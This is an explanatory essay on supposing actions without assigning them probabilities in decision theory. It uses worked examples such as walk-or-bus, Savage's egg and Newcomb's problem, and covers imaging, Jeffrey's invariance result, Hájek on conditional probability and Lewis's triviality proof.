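# Counterfactuals Without Probabilities in Decision-Theoretic Agents

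## What is the difference between supposing an action and believing it will happen?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. On the usual account, the agent compares the likely consequences of its available actions and takes the one with the best prospects, so it has to consider actions it won't take. For example, a traveller considers walking before deciding to take the bus. Philosophers and computer scientists call these untaken possibilities "counterfactuals", and they disagree about whether an agent should assign probabilities to them.

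In one way of building an agent, the agent supposes an action, such as "I walk", by temporarily taking it as given to see what follows. It assigns no probability to this supposition, but it does assign probabilities to what it expects to follow, such as arriving on time. The word "counterfactual" can be confusing here because people use it for the supposition, for what is expected to follow, and for a third thing.

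### Walking or taking the bus

An agent has an appointment across town and has two *options*, walking or taking the bus. The possible *outcomes* are arriving on time and arriving late. *Utility* measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and here it is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. *Credence* is degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the axioms of probability, so credences in mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case add up to 1. The agent thinks that walking gives it a 0.6 chance of being on time and that the bus gives it a 0.9 chance.

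| Option supposed | On time | Late | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Bus | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The two on-time probabilities add up to 1.5, which is allowed because they belong to different rows, and only the probabilities within a row have to add up to 1. A taxi with a 0.95 chance of being on time would add a third row and leave the other two unchanged. In a distribution over the options themselves, any probability given to the taxi would have to come from walking or the bus.

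Such a distribution would give the probability that the agent walks. Someone waiting at the appointment might want this, because she needs a probability for each option to work out how likely the agent is to be on time. If she thinks the two options are equally likely, her answer is 0.75. The agent doesn't need these probabilities to choose, because it can see that the bus is better by comparing the entries in the on-time column.

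P(O‖A) is the agent's credence in an outcome O under the supposition of an option A, so here P(on time‖walk) = 0.6. The double bar distinguishes it from the conditional probability P(O|A), which textbooks usually define as P(O and A) divided by P(A). Unlike that ratio, P(O‖A) does not require a probability for A.

### Three things called "counterfactual"

For an agent that is going to take the bus, "counterfactual" can refer to walking, an option it merely supposes. The word can also refer to the conditional statement "If the agent were to walk, it would arrive on time", or A □→ O in David Lewis's notation. Some authors use it for the whole "walk" row of the table, the distribution P(·‖A), where the dot stands for any outcome.

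The option, the conditional and the distribution are different kinds of object. The option is an input to the agent's reasoning, and the distribution is the output. The conditional is a statement about the world, which a person might believe more or less strongly.

The design claim is that, for every option A on the agent's list, P(·‖A) is a probability distribution, but the agent has no credence in A itself. In a probability distribution, no entry is negative, the entries for all the outcomes sum to 1, and the probability of "O or O′" is the sum of their probabilities when O and O′ exclude each other. Having no credence in A is different from having a credence of zero. An agent with zero credence in walking is certain that it will not walk, and it would have to divide by zero to calculate P(O|A) as a ratio. An agent built to the design assigns no credence to walking at all. The claim leaves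 open whether the conditional A □→ O has a probability and whether that probability equals P(O‖A), both of which philosophers dispute.

The "if" part of a counterfactual conditional can be true, despite the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who says that if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The doctor may well be arguing that Jones did ingest arsenic. Some authors keep the word "counterfactual" for cases with a false "if" part, and a few hold that the grammar does in some sense assume falsity. The wider use, which allows a true "if" part, is convenient for describing an agent's choice, because the agent will take one of its options and asks the same question about that option as about the rest.

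### Two ways of supposing

A person can suppose the same thing in two ways and reach opposite conclusions. The standard example comes from the philosopher Ernest Adams (1970). *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) phrases it as two instructions, "suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy" and "suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy." Anyone who follows the first will conclude that someone else shot him, because Kennedy was certainly shot, while those who follow the second will tend to conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

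In the first kind, *indicative* supposition, the person adjusts her opinions as she would on learning that Oswald didn't do it. In the second, *subjunctive* supposition, she adjusts them as if an outside change had made it true that he didn't. Eva and colleagues call such a change a "local miracle" or an "ideal intervention".

The two suppositions give different results because only the indicative one lets a person keep using the knowledge that somebody shot Kennedy as a premise (Elstein and Williams 2014, *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*). Under the subjunctive one, the person has to go back to how things stood before the shot and work out what would have happened without it. If a second gunman was waiting, Kennedy dies anyway. Elstein and Williams therefore treat it as unsettled whether someone else would have shot him. This is more cautious than the verdict of Eva and colleagues,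 but the difference probably has more to do with their assumptions about Dallas in 1963 than with how to suppose. The indicative verdict also depends on the evidence. "If the Bolsheviks did not shoot the Romanovs, someone else did" is a poor inference for a reader whose only evidence of a shooting points to the Bolsheviks.

The two ways of supposing an action give the same answer for many everyday options, including the walk-or-bus example as it stands. They would differ if school holidays, which the agent does not keep track of, both cleared the roads and somehow inclined it towards the bus. "Suppose I do in fact take the bus" would then be some evidence that it is a holiday, so the agent's figure for arriving on time should rise above 0.9. "Suppose I were to take the bus" would provide no such evidence, so the figure would stay at 0.9.

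The two main schools of decision theory disagree about which kind of supposition a deliberating agent should use. Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by their probability under indicative supposition, which it identifies with conditional probability, while causal decision theory weighs them by their probability under subjunctive supposition. Elstein and Williams write both theories with one formula and change only the kind of supposition that supplies the weights. In *Why would you do that?*, Wolfgang Schwarz, who favours the causal theory, describes an average weighted by "your credence on the subjunctive supposition that you make the relevant choice". He offers this as a loose statement, and his worry about the theory is how to spell it out.

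Subjunctive supposition is also useful outside choice, which helps explain why people think through hypotheses they know to be false. Elstein and Williams describe an investigator after an explosion. If she supposes indicatively that chemical X was present, she still concludes that the explosion happened, because she already knows it did, so this doesn't test the hypothesis. She has to ask subjunctively whether X would have produced an explosion, and compare the answer with what she saw.

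### Supposition as a function

Eva and colleagues give a formal definition that covers both ways. It starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, and treats a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true. Let 𝒜 be the set of propositions under consideration and C the set of all probability functions over them. A theory of supposition is then a function

f : C × 𝒜 → C

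The function f takes the agent's present credence function c and a proposition S, and returns another credence function, f(c, S), which represents the opinions the agent should have under the supposition of S. In the notation above, P(O‖A) is the value that f(P, A) assigns to O. Each row of the table is one output of f, and since every output is a member of C, every row is a probability distribution.

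Two well-known rules specify the function. *Conditionalization*, the usual rule for indicative supposition, sets the new credence in X to c(X and S) divided by c(S), when c(S) is above zero. It discards the worlds where S is false and scales up the others in proportion. *Imaging*, which Lewis introduced in 1976, is the best-known rule for subjunctive supposition. Every world where S is true keeps its probability, and the probability of every other world moves to the closest world where S is true. The rule assumes there is always exactly one closest world.

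Three worlds are enough to show the Kennedy example in numbers. The invented credences in the second column describe someone who is nearly sure that Oswald acted alone. The supposition is that Oswald did not shoot.

| World | Credence before | After conditionalization | After imaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oswald alone shot Kennedy | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else shot Kennedy | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
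| Nobody shot Kennedy | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

Conditionalization divides 0.05 by 0.05 and makes it certain that someone else did it. Imaging leaves that world at 0.05 and moves the 0.95 from the world where Oswald shot to the most similar world where he didn't, which here is the world where nobody shoots. So imaging can put nearly all of a person's credence on a world she had ruled out. Conditionalization can't, because it only multiplies existing credences, and multiplying zero gives zero.

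Conditionalization and imaging both change the probabilities as little as possible, but they measure the change differently. Conditionalization preserves the ratios between the probabilities of all the worlds where S is true. Imaging moves the probability of each world where S is false to the most similar worlds where S is true. Eva and colleagues call the first kind of minimality global and the second local.

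Elstein and Williams see no uncontroversial formal rule for subjunctive supposition. They read the competing versions of causal decision theory as attempts to supply one, some using objective chances and others using counterfactual conditionals. Whatever the rule, the result has to fit the agent's other beliefs. In their example, Sian thinks that she would clear a tall building if she tried to leap over it. She is very likely irrational, unless she also has odd beliefs about her muscles or gravity. The 0.6 for walking must likewise fit the agent's beliefs about the distance and the time.

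The supposition S is a member of 𝒜, and c assigns a probability to every member of 𝒜, so under this definition an agent already has a credence in "I walk" before it supposes anything. This does not fit the design. Conditionalization divides by the credence in "I walk". Imaging doesn't, but it also starts with credences over worlds where the agent walks and worlds where it doesn't. To get an agent with no credence in its options, a designer has to move the options from 𝒜 to a separate list. The function then takes an option from that list, together with credences about everything else, and returns a distribution over outcomes.

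### How supposing differs from learning

Learning a proposition, like supposing it, changes one credence function into another, and the standard rule for learning is conditionalization. But the philosopher Brian Skyrms called supposing and updating "distinct mental processes for which different rules are appropriate". Arló Costa takes this passage as a starting point in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*.

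The plainest difference is that a learner replaces her old beliefs, while someone who supposes something keeps them and drops the hypothetical ones when she has finished. Arló Costa adds that a person can refuse evidence but cannot refuse a supposition in the same way. If someone tells her that the buses are on strike, she may decide that her informant is wrong. But if she agrees to suppose a strike, she must accept within the supposition that there is one. Theorists of belief change call this requirement the axiom of success. An agent that supposes walking therefore treats walking as settled while the supposition lasts, and it can then treat taking the bus as settled in the same way, without predicting that it will do either.

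Elstein and Williams note a subtler difference in passing. A person can suppose that a pipe has burst at home and that she has no idea of it, but she cannot learn that it has burst and still have no idea of it, because whoever learns something comes to believe that she believes it. This matters for choice because an agent that learned it was going to walk would know what it was going to do and have little left to deliberate about, while supposing that it walks gives it no such knowledge.

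An agent may also need to suppose something to which it gives zero probability. Arló Costa considers a convinced believer in the Warren Commission's finding that Oswald alone killed Kennedy. Her credence that Oswald didn't do it is zero, yet she readily accepts that if Oswald didn't, someone else did. The ratio definition of conditional probability gives no value here, since it divides zero by zero. Arló Costa, like other authors, instead uses a two-place probability function, which takes P(X|A) as basic and so can have a value even where P(A) is zero. Indicative supposition still has limits on this account. Asked to suppose that, as a matter of fact, nobody killed Kennedy, people tend to give up and reply with something like "then I am the Pope". They can easily suppose subjunctively that nobody had killed him, and sensibly conclude that Lyndon Johnson would not have become president. Similarly,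 an agent that is sure it will take the bus gives walking zero probability, and a good design should still let it compare the two.

People also judge differently when they suppose something than when they learn it. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a person's probability for an event after learning B should equal the conditional probability she gave it beforehand. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) compared these two probabilities in three experiments and found that they differed substantially. Supposing B appeared to change people's judgments less than learning B did. This suggests that asking people to suppose something is a poor substitute for telling them, but because the finding concerns how people actually judge, it is compatible with the view that the two probabilities should match.

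### Could, would and should

In 2009, Anna Salamon described a simple "could, would, should" design for an artificial agent. The agent's program has a list of alternatives, a₁ to aₙ, which it simply labels as actions it could take. Each alternative aᵢ has an expected payoff U(aᵢ), which the program labels as what would happen. The program then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. With the utilities above, the alternatives are walk and bus, their expected payoffs are 0.6 and 0.9, and the program takes the bus.

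This specification doesn't include the probability that the program will pick a given alternative or explain where the payoffs come from. Salamon stressed that one could build such an agent around any made-up list with any made-up numbers. She asked what makes some "woulds" better than others, and she thought this question was harder than it looks. If the program is deterministic and bound to output a₁, then asking what would happen if it did a₂ means asking about something that cannot happen. The program needs to interpret the question in a way that doesn't lead to the answer that the laws of physics would have failed.

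Readers objected that the description fits almost anything. One who saw a draft asked what other kind of agent there could be. Another gave the example of a planet, which "could" be somewhere else if the bodies around it had different masses and positions, and which "should" move according to the law of gravitation. If a planet fits the description, we learn nothing about an agent from being told that it has this architecture.

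Salamon had excluded rivers and thermostats from the start because they contain no explicit model of alternatives. She replied to the reader of the draft that people treat "could" and "would" with the same misplaced confidence as beginning students who expect to add fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators. When a teacher stops them, these students demand to know why, as though the burden of proof were on the teacher. Anyone who wants to use "could" and "would" in a design has to show how to build something that computes them and what an agent gains from having them.

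This reply concerns the burden of proof and does not clarify the distinction between the agent and the planet. Another participant in the discussion proposed looking inside the system to see whether it works out several possible outputs and their predicted consequences before settling on one. A chess program that searches through possible moves passes this test, but one that looks up its moves in a table fails, even if it plays exactly the same game. The planet also fails. The test is hard to apply to a brain, and one critic said he knew of no way to make the judgment precise. But it is precise enough for the design claim, which concerns what an agent's model of its choice contains. A planet has no such model from which a probability could be missing.

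## How does an agent rank actions without giving them probabilities?

Salamon's program started from a ready-made expected payoff for each alternative. In decision theory, an agent works these payoffs out from its beliefs and utilities, in four steps:

1. It lists its options.
2. It supposes each option A in turn and forms P(·‖A), a probability distribution over outcomes.
3. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the outcome's utility, u(O), and adds up the results: U(A) = Σ P(O‖A) × u(O), where Σ stands for the sum over all outcomes O.
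4. It takes the option with the largest U(A), or any of the largest if there is a tie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the same procedure in words and adds that the outcome probabilities "depend on the option".

The walk-or-bus example is less one-sided if arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late is worth 0, and the bus fare is 2. A passenger who arrives on time ends up with 8, and one who arrives late ends up with −2.

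| Option | On time | Late | U(A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Bus | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 | 7 |

The agent takes the bus. If the fare rose above 3, it would walk.

An agent's options must be described in a way that leaves open what she doesn't know. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone who finds a blueberry but suspects it is a poisonous tutsan berry. If her options include "eat a blueberry", the calculation leaves out the risk of poison, because blueberries aren't poisonous. The option has to be "eat a berry from this bush" instead. Schwarz also wants the list of options to include only what the agent's decision can bring about, which excludes "lift off into the sky" even if its expected utility is high.

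### Savage's acts are functions

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the classic version of this approach, puts all the uncertainty into *states*, the facts the agent doesn't know or choose. Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, quotes Savage's definition: "an act is a function, attaching the consequence f(s) to the state s". In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be bad. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Shaffer supplies utilities for the six possible results.

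| Act | Egg is good | Egg is bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break into bowl | 6 | 1 |
| Break into saucer | 4 | 3 |
| Throw away | 2 | 5 |

The expected utility of an act f is Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s. If the egg is as likely to be good as bad, all three acts score 3.5 and the cook may do any of them. If its probability of being good rises to 0.8, the scores become 5, 3.8 and 2.6, and the cook should use the bowl. Only the egg's condition has probabilities here. An act has none because it is a function, and a function, such as "multiply by two", can't be true or false. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, reports a reviewer's summary of how a game theorist might see such a table: the agent can select an act but not a state, and has beliefs about states but not about acts.

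The walk-or-bus problem also fits this form if each state specifies how both journeys would turn out. The credences below are invented to match the earlier figures.

| State | Credence | Walk | Bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either way would be on time | 0.55 | 10 | 8 |
| Only the bus would be on time | 0.35 | 0 | 8 |
| Only walking would be on time | 0.05 | 10 | −2 |
| Neither would be on time | 0.05 | 0 | −2 |

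The agent arrives on time by walking in states whose credences sum to 0.6 and by taking the bus in states whose credences sum to 0.9, so the values are again 6 and 7.

Choosing the action that does better in every state works only if the states are independent of the actions. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who takes "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as her states and finds that not studying is better in both. If passing is worth 10 and a free evening is worth 1, not studying gives her 11 rather than 10 when she passes, and 1 rather than 0 when she fails. But if studying raises her chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9, studying has an expected value of 9 and not studying only 4. Her mistake was to treat the chance of passing as the same whether or not she studied.

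Shaffer objects that Savage's definition also hides the agent's causal knowledge. Logically, cracking an egg into a bowl might turn the eggs to gold or make them fly away, and the cook can fill in the table only because she knows it will do neither. The objection seems right, though it is more a limit of the theory than an error in it. Savage's theory ranks acts once the agent knows what each would lead to in each state, and that knowledge has to come from elsewhere.

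### Jeffrey's acts are propositions

Richard Jeffrey, in 1965, dropped the distinction between acts and states. In a later statement that Schwarz quotes, "the human agent is taken to be part of nature", so acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. "I take the bus" is then the same kind of thing as "the road is clear", and it can have a probability too. The value of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(O|A) × u(O, A)

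where u(O, A) is the utility of getting O by doing A, so that the fare counts. In Jeffrey's theory, as Armendt sets it out, the rational choice is the act with the greatest V(A). Because the probabilities are conditional on the act, the student can keep her two states and still get the right answer. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* counts this as Jeffrey's improvement on Savage.

Jeffrey's agent can evaluate its actions without first predicting its own choice. Although the ratio definition of P(O|A) divides by P(A), P(A) cancels out. If the agent's credence that it will take the bus is a, then its credence that it will take the bus and arrive on time is a × 0.9, and dividing by a leaves 0.9 for any a above zero.

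The general result takes one more line. Suppose that the agent's credences change from P to P′, that every option keeps a credence above zero, and that P′(O|A) = P(O|A) for every outcome and option. Then

V′(A) = Σ P′(O|A) × u(O, A) = Σ P(O|A) × u(O, A) = V(A)

and no option changes in value. The act credences alter only how much probability each option has to share among its outcomes, and not the proportions in which it shares it.

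| Credence in taking the bus | Credence in "bus and on time" | V(walk) | V(bus) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 6 | 7 | 6.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 6 | 7 | 6.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 6 | 7 | 6.99 |

The act credences do affect the last column, which gives the average value of the whole situation, P(walk) × V(walk) + P(bus) × V(bus). This average would be useful to the agent if it were deciding the day before whether to accept the appointment. But it doesn't help the agent choose between walking and the bus, because subtracting the same number from both values can't change their order. At even credences, for example, the bus is half a point above the average and walking is half a point below.

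The invariance result depends on P(O|A) staying fixed, but news that changes an agent's act credences often changes P(O|A) too. If the agent hears that today is a school holiday, it may become more confident both that it will take the bus and that the bus will be on time. V(bus) then rises because the agent expects clearer roads, not because it now expects to take the bus.

The result can also fail if an option on the list covers several different actions. Suppose the agent can also take a taxi, which has a 0.95 chance of being on time and costs 6, so it is worth 3.5, but the list contains only "walk" and "take a vehicle". The value of taking a vehicle is then an average of 7 for the bus and 3.5 for the taxi, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each one if it takes a vehicle. If the two are equally likely, taking a vehicle is worth 5.25 and ranks below walking. If the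 bus is nine times as likely as the taxi, taking a vehicle is worth 6.65 and ranks above walking. The ranking therefore depends on the agent's prediction of its own choice. To avoid this, the list should contain the bus and the taxi separately and leave out "take a vehicle". Schwarz proposes that nothing counts as an option if a more specific option entails it.

### Options with zero credence, or none

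The cancellation fails when the agent is certain that it will take the bus, because the ratio for walking is then zero divided by zero. Jeffrey's formula therefore gives no value for walking to compare with the value of the bus. A program that can prove which option it will take has the same problem with every other option.

One repair is to require a rational agent to give nonzero credence to everything possible. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, points out that this requirement conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for learning. Someone who sees a die land on an odd number and conditionalizes on that gives zero credence to its having landed on an even one. Her probability that it landed even, *given that it landed even*, should surely still be 1, but the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

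Hájek is mainly concerned with probabilities that don't exist at all. Suppose he shows you a coin that you believe is fair and asks how likely it is to land heads, given that he tosses it fairly. The answer is one half. According to the ratio definition, you get this by dividing your credence that he tosses the coin and it lands heads by your credence that he tosses it. But he hasn't told you whether he will toss it, so you probably have no credence that he will, in which case the ratio is undefined and can't equal one half.

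He considers three replies:

- **You should give the toss a probability of one half, because you have no reason to favour either side.** By the same reasoning, "he tosses it while whistling 'Waltzing Matilda'" gets one half, and so does "he tosses it while singing 'The Star-Spangled Banner'". These can't all be right, since nobody can whistle one tune while singing another, and the two together would already be more probable than the toss.
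- **You can know a ratio without knowing its terms.** Someone who sees two children balanced on a seesaw knows that their weights are equal without knowing what they weigh. Hájek answers that the children do have weights, whereas your credence in the toss isn't hidden from you but missing.
- **Every way of filling the gap gives the same answer.** Whatever positive credence you might have had in the toss, the ratio would have been one half. Hájek replies that this is no longer the ratio definition, since it brings in a whole set of possible credence functions, and that it misdescribes someone who has chosen to have no opinion.

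For anyone building an agent, the last reply is better than Hájek allows. By the invariance result, a designer who needs a number for P(walk) can use any placeholder above zero without changing Jeffrey's ranking. But the placeholder also affects the average value of the situation and the agent's overall credence that it will arrive on time, and in those calculations an arbitrary number would be treated as a belief.

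Hájek's own solution is to take conditional probability as basic, as Arló Costa does, and to define the ordinary probability of X as its probability given something that is bound to be true. Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi had each worked out axioms for probability on this basis. The important one in Popper's system, with a comma for "given", is

P(X and Y, Z) = P(X, Y and Z) × P(Y, Z)

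If Z must be true, it drops out and leaves P(X and Y) = P(X, Y) × P(Y). When P(Y) is above zero, dividing by it gives the usual ratio formula, P(X, Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y). The formula therefore still applies as a constraint whenever all its terms exist. Hájek says that when they don't exist, there is nothing for it to constrain.

For the agent that is certain to take the bus, the same equation becomes 0 = P(on time, walk) × 0, which any number satisfies, including 0.6. The axioms therefore allow the agent to have a belief about walking but don't determine it, and the agent still has to get the 0.6 from what it knows about the distance and its pace. Popper's system also gives every proposition a probability given every other, including the probability of walking given something that is bound to be true, so it handles options with zero credence but doesn't remove act credences. Rényi's version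 is closer to what the design requires, because it specifies separately which propositions can be conditioned on. These could include walking and taking the bus, even if neither has a probability of its own.

Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, presents Hájek as perhaps the most prominent of those who take conditional probability as basic. But Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reviews the pitfalls of conditioning on propositions with zero probability and concludes that such probabilities are mostly more trouble than they are worth. In an example of Hájek's, a point lands at random on a globe, and we want the probability that it is in the western hemisphere given that it is on the equator. The equator has no area, so its probability is zero. We can approach it through a series of ever thinner bands, but the answer depends on their shape, since bands of even width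 give one half and bands that are fatter in the west give more. An agent choosing between two ways of crossing town doesn't need such limits, so this difficulty gives it little reason to avoid basic conditional probabilities.

### One formula for two theories

The formula in step three leaves open how the agent supposes an option. Kment observes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that most decision theories fit the formula, and credits its general form to the philosophers James Joyce and Adam Elga. The evidential theory uses P(O|A), and the causal theory uses credences under subjunctive supposition.

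Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) adds that indicative supposition never forces anyone to revise their view of a fact they are certain of. An agent that is certain it will take the bus can't suppose indicatively that it walks without breaking this rule, so zero-credence options are more of a worry for evidential theorists than for causal ones.

To use the causal version, an agent needs a way of calculating credences under subjunctive supposition. One is imaging, which the three-world Kennedy table illustrated. Another averages over *dependency hypotheses*. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes these as maximally complete specifications of how the things that the agent cares about might depend on what it does. Writing K for such a hypothesis, he gives the formula

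U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The four states in the walk-or-bus table, such as "only the bus would be on time", are simple dependency hypotheses. The calculation is therefore the same as Savage's, but each state must determine what would follow from each option, and the agent's choice must not influence which state is true.

A dependency hypothesis can also leave the outcome partly to chance. *Letters from Long Ago* proposes a version in which the agent first averages over an option's possible outcomes at each possible world, and then averages over the worlds. For example, suppose the bus has a 0.95 chance of being on time if the roads are clear and a 0.7 chance if they are busy, and the agent's credence in clear roads is 0.8. Its credence in arriving on time, supposing it takes the bus, is (0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.9.

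A causal theorist weights the chances by P(clear), while an evidential theorist weights them by P(clear|bus). In the school-holiday case, if the agent's credence that the roads are clear given that it takes the bus is 0.9, the evidential figure for arriving on time is (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.925, while the causal figure stays at 0.9.

Filling in u(A, K) is sometimes harder than these examples suggest. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz considers a woman who stays away from a cliff edge because she is afraid of heights. The outcome of going there depends on what her motives would have been. If they would have been different, she wouldn't have been afraid and might have enjoyed the view, which wrongly makes going look like a good choice. If they would have been the same, a glitch in her brain would have taken her there, and she would probably have turned round at once and looked for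 a doctor. She has neither situation in mind when she considers going. A commenter suggested stipulating that people keep acting on the reasons for their choice. Schwarz replied by asking what the woman would be thinking on the way there if she had no reason to go. The problem remains open, and it affects every version of causal decision theory that relies on what would happen if the agent chose differently.

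### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the evidential and causal theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor guessed the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever option the agent takes, and utility equals dollars.

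For an evidential theorist, the probability of the million is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So an evidential agent takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

For a causal theorist, there are two dependency hypotheses, "the million is there" and "the million is not there", and nothing the agent does now affects which is true. Let p be the agent's credence that it is there:

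U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so a causal agent takes both boxes.

The agent's credence about its own choice does affect the causal calculation through p, its credence in the million. If the agent is certain it will take one box, p is 0.9, and if it is certain it will take both, p is 0.1. In general, if its credence in one-boxing is a, then p is 0.1 + 0.8a.

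| Credence in one-boxing | p | U(one box) | U(two boxes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |

Changing the act credences can therefore move both causal values by $800,000 without changing the gap between them. This is weaker than the result for Jeffrey's theory, where the values themselves don't move. The gap stays the same here because two-boxing is better by the same amount under both hypotheses. When one option is better under one hypothesis and worse under the other, changing the act credences can reverse the causal ranking.

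Kment gives two arguments for taking both boxes. The simpler one is that the choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, and whatever is in it, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. The second is that if the agent could look inside, it would take both boxes whether it saw the million or nothing. Since it knows in advance what it would do with better information, it should do that now. Evidential theorists can reply, correctly, that one-boxers can expect far more money, an average of $900,000 with this predictor against $101,000 for two-boxers.

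The simpler argument, called the argument from dominance, is less reliable than it looks. Kment discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed in which the same reasoning gives a strange result. An agent must either raise its arm or keep it down. The agent is certain that the world is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. The payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the world, together with the actual laws, guarantees that the agent keeps its arm down.

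| Option | Inevitable that the arm stays down | Not inevitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent can't affect the past or the laws, and raising its arm is $9 better in each column, so on the standard causal calculation it should raise its arm, whatever its act credences are. But if it raises its arm, it was not inevitable that the arm would stay down, and the agent loses $1. If the world is deterministic and the agent keeps its arm down, that was inevitable, and it wins $1. The agent knows this beforehand. Ahmed and Kment think it should keep its arm down.

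A causal theorist could insist on raising the arm, but would then be recommending a bet the agent is certain to lose over one it is certain to win. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an imperfect predictor leaves every combination of choice and contents possible. Kment combines causal and evidential decision theory. An agent should evaluate an option evidentially on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its action, and causally on the assumption that they don't. It should then average the two results, weighting each by how likely it thinks the assumption is. This gives the answer Kment wants for the arm, but he then disagrees with orthodox causal theorists about some versions of Newcomb's problem.

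## Is a belief under a supposition the probability of an "if" statement?

Evidential and causal decision theory both need a number for how likely an outcome O is under the supposition of an option A. One appealing proposal is that this number is the agent's credence in an ordinary statement, "if A, O". An agent with P(on time‖bus) = 0.9 would then be 90% confident in the statement "if I take the bus, I will be on time". Suppositional belief would not be a separate kind of belief, and a designer could replace it with credences in "if" statements.

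The idea works well at first for indicative conditionals. Suppose that someone has rolled a fair die and covered it. How likely is it that, if the roll is even, it is a six? The natural answer is one in three, which is also the conditional probability of a six given an even roll. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, generalized this by introducing a conditional proposition, written here as A → O, with the probability

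P(A → O) = P(O|A), whenever P(A) is above zero.

### Lewis's triviality result

In 1976, David Lewis proved that this equation cannot hold in general. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, reviews the argument and extends it. The proof needs four assumptions:

- "If A, O" expresses a proposition, and its probability obeys the usual laws.
- It expresses the same proposition whatever the agent's credences are.
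- The equation holds for every credence function that represents a possible system of belief.
- An agent with such a credence function who conditionalizes on new information ends up with another such function.

Take any A and O for which "A and O" and "A and not-O" both have probabilities above zero.

1. P(A → O) = P(A → O|O) × P(O) + P(A → O|not-O) × P(not-O). This is a law of probability, and it applies because A → O is a proposition.
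2. P(A → O|O) = P(O|A and O) = 1. An agent who learns O has a new credence function, and the equation holds for that function too. Since the agent is now certain of O, the probability of O given A is 1.
3. P(A → O|not-O) = P(O|A and not-O) = 0, by the same reasoning for an agent who learns not-O.
4. P(A → O) = 1 × P(O) + 0 × P(not-O) = P(O), from the first three lines.
5. P(O|A) = P(O), by the equation again.

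The last line implies that A never changes the probability of O, which is clearly false for the die. Let A be "the roll is even" and O be "the roll is a six". The fourth line gives the conditional a probability of 1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6 = 1/6, but the equation initially gave it 1/3.

A proposition whose probability matches a conditional probability can stop matching it when someone learns something new. The conditional "if the roll is even, it's a six" is presumably true if the roll is a six and false if it is a two or a four. If it is also true in a third of the cases where the roll is odd, its probability is 1/6 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/3, the same as the probability of a six given an even roll. Now suppose someone peeks and reports that the roll isn't a six. Odd rolls make up 3/5 of the remaining cases, so the conditional has a probability of 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/5, but the probability of a six given an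 even roll is now zero.

### Ways to escape the proof

Some critics reject the assumption about learning. One objection is that people's evidence is usually specific, so nobody's total evidence is ever just "not a six". Lewis replied with a version of the proof in which the agent learns which of a finite set of specific, mutually exclusive propositions is true. Another objection is that a reasonable person never becomes completely certain of her evidence, since she would then have to bet at any odds that she hadn't misread it.

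To answer this, Lewis used Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Suppose a blurred glimpse of the die raises the probability of a six by x but doesn't change any probability given a six or given no six. The probability of any fixed proposition then changes linearly with x. The probability of a six given an even roll is (1/6 + x) / (1/2 + 0.6x), which is not linear in x, so no fixed proposition can have that probability for every x.

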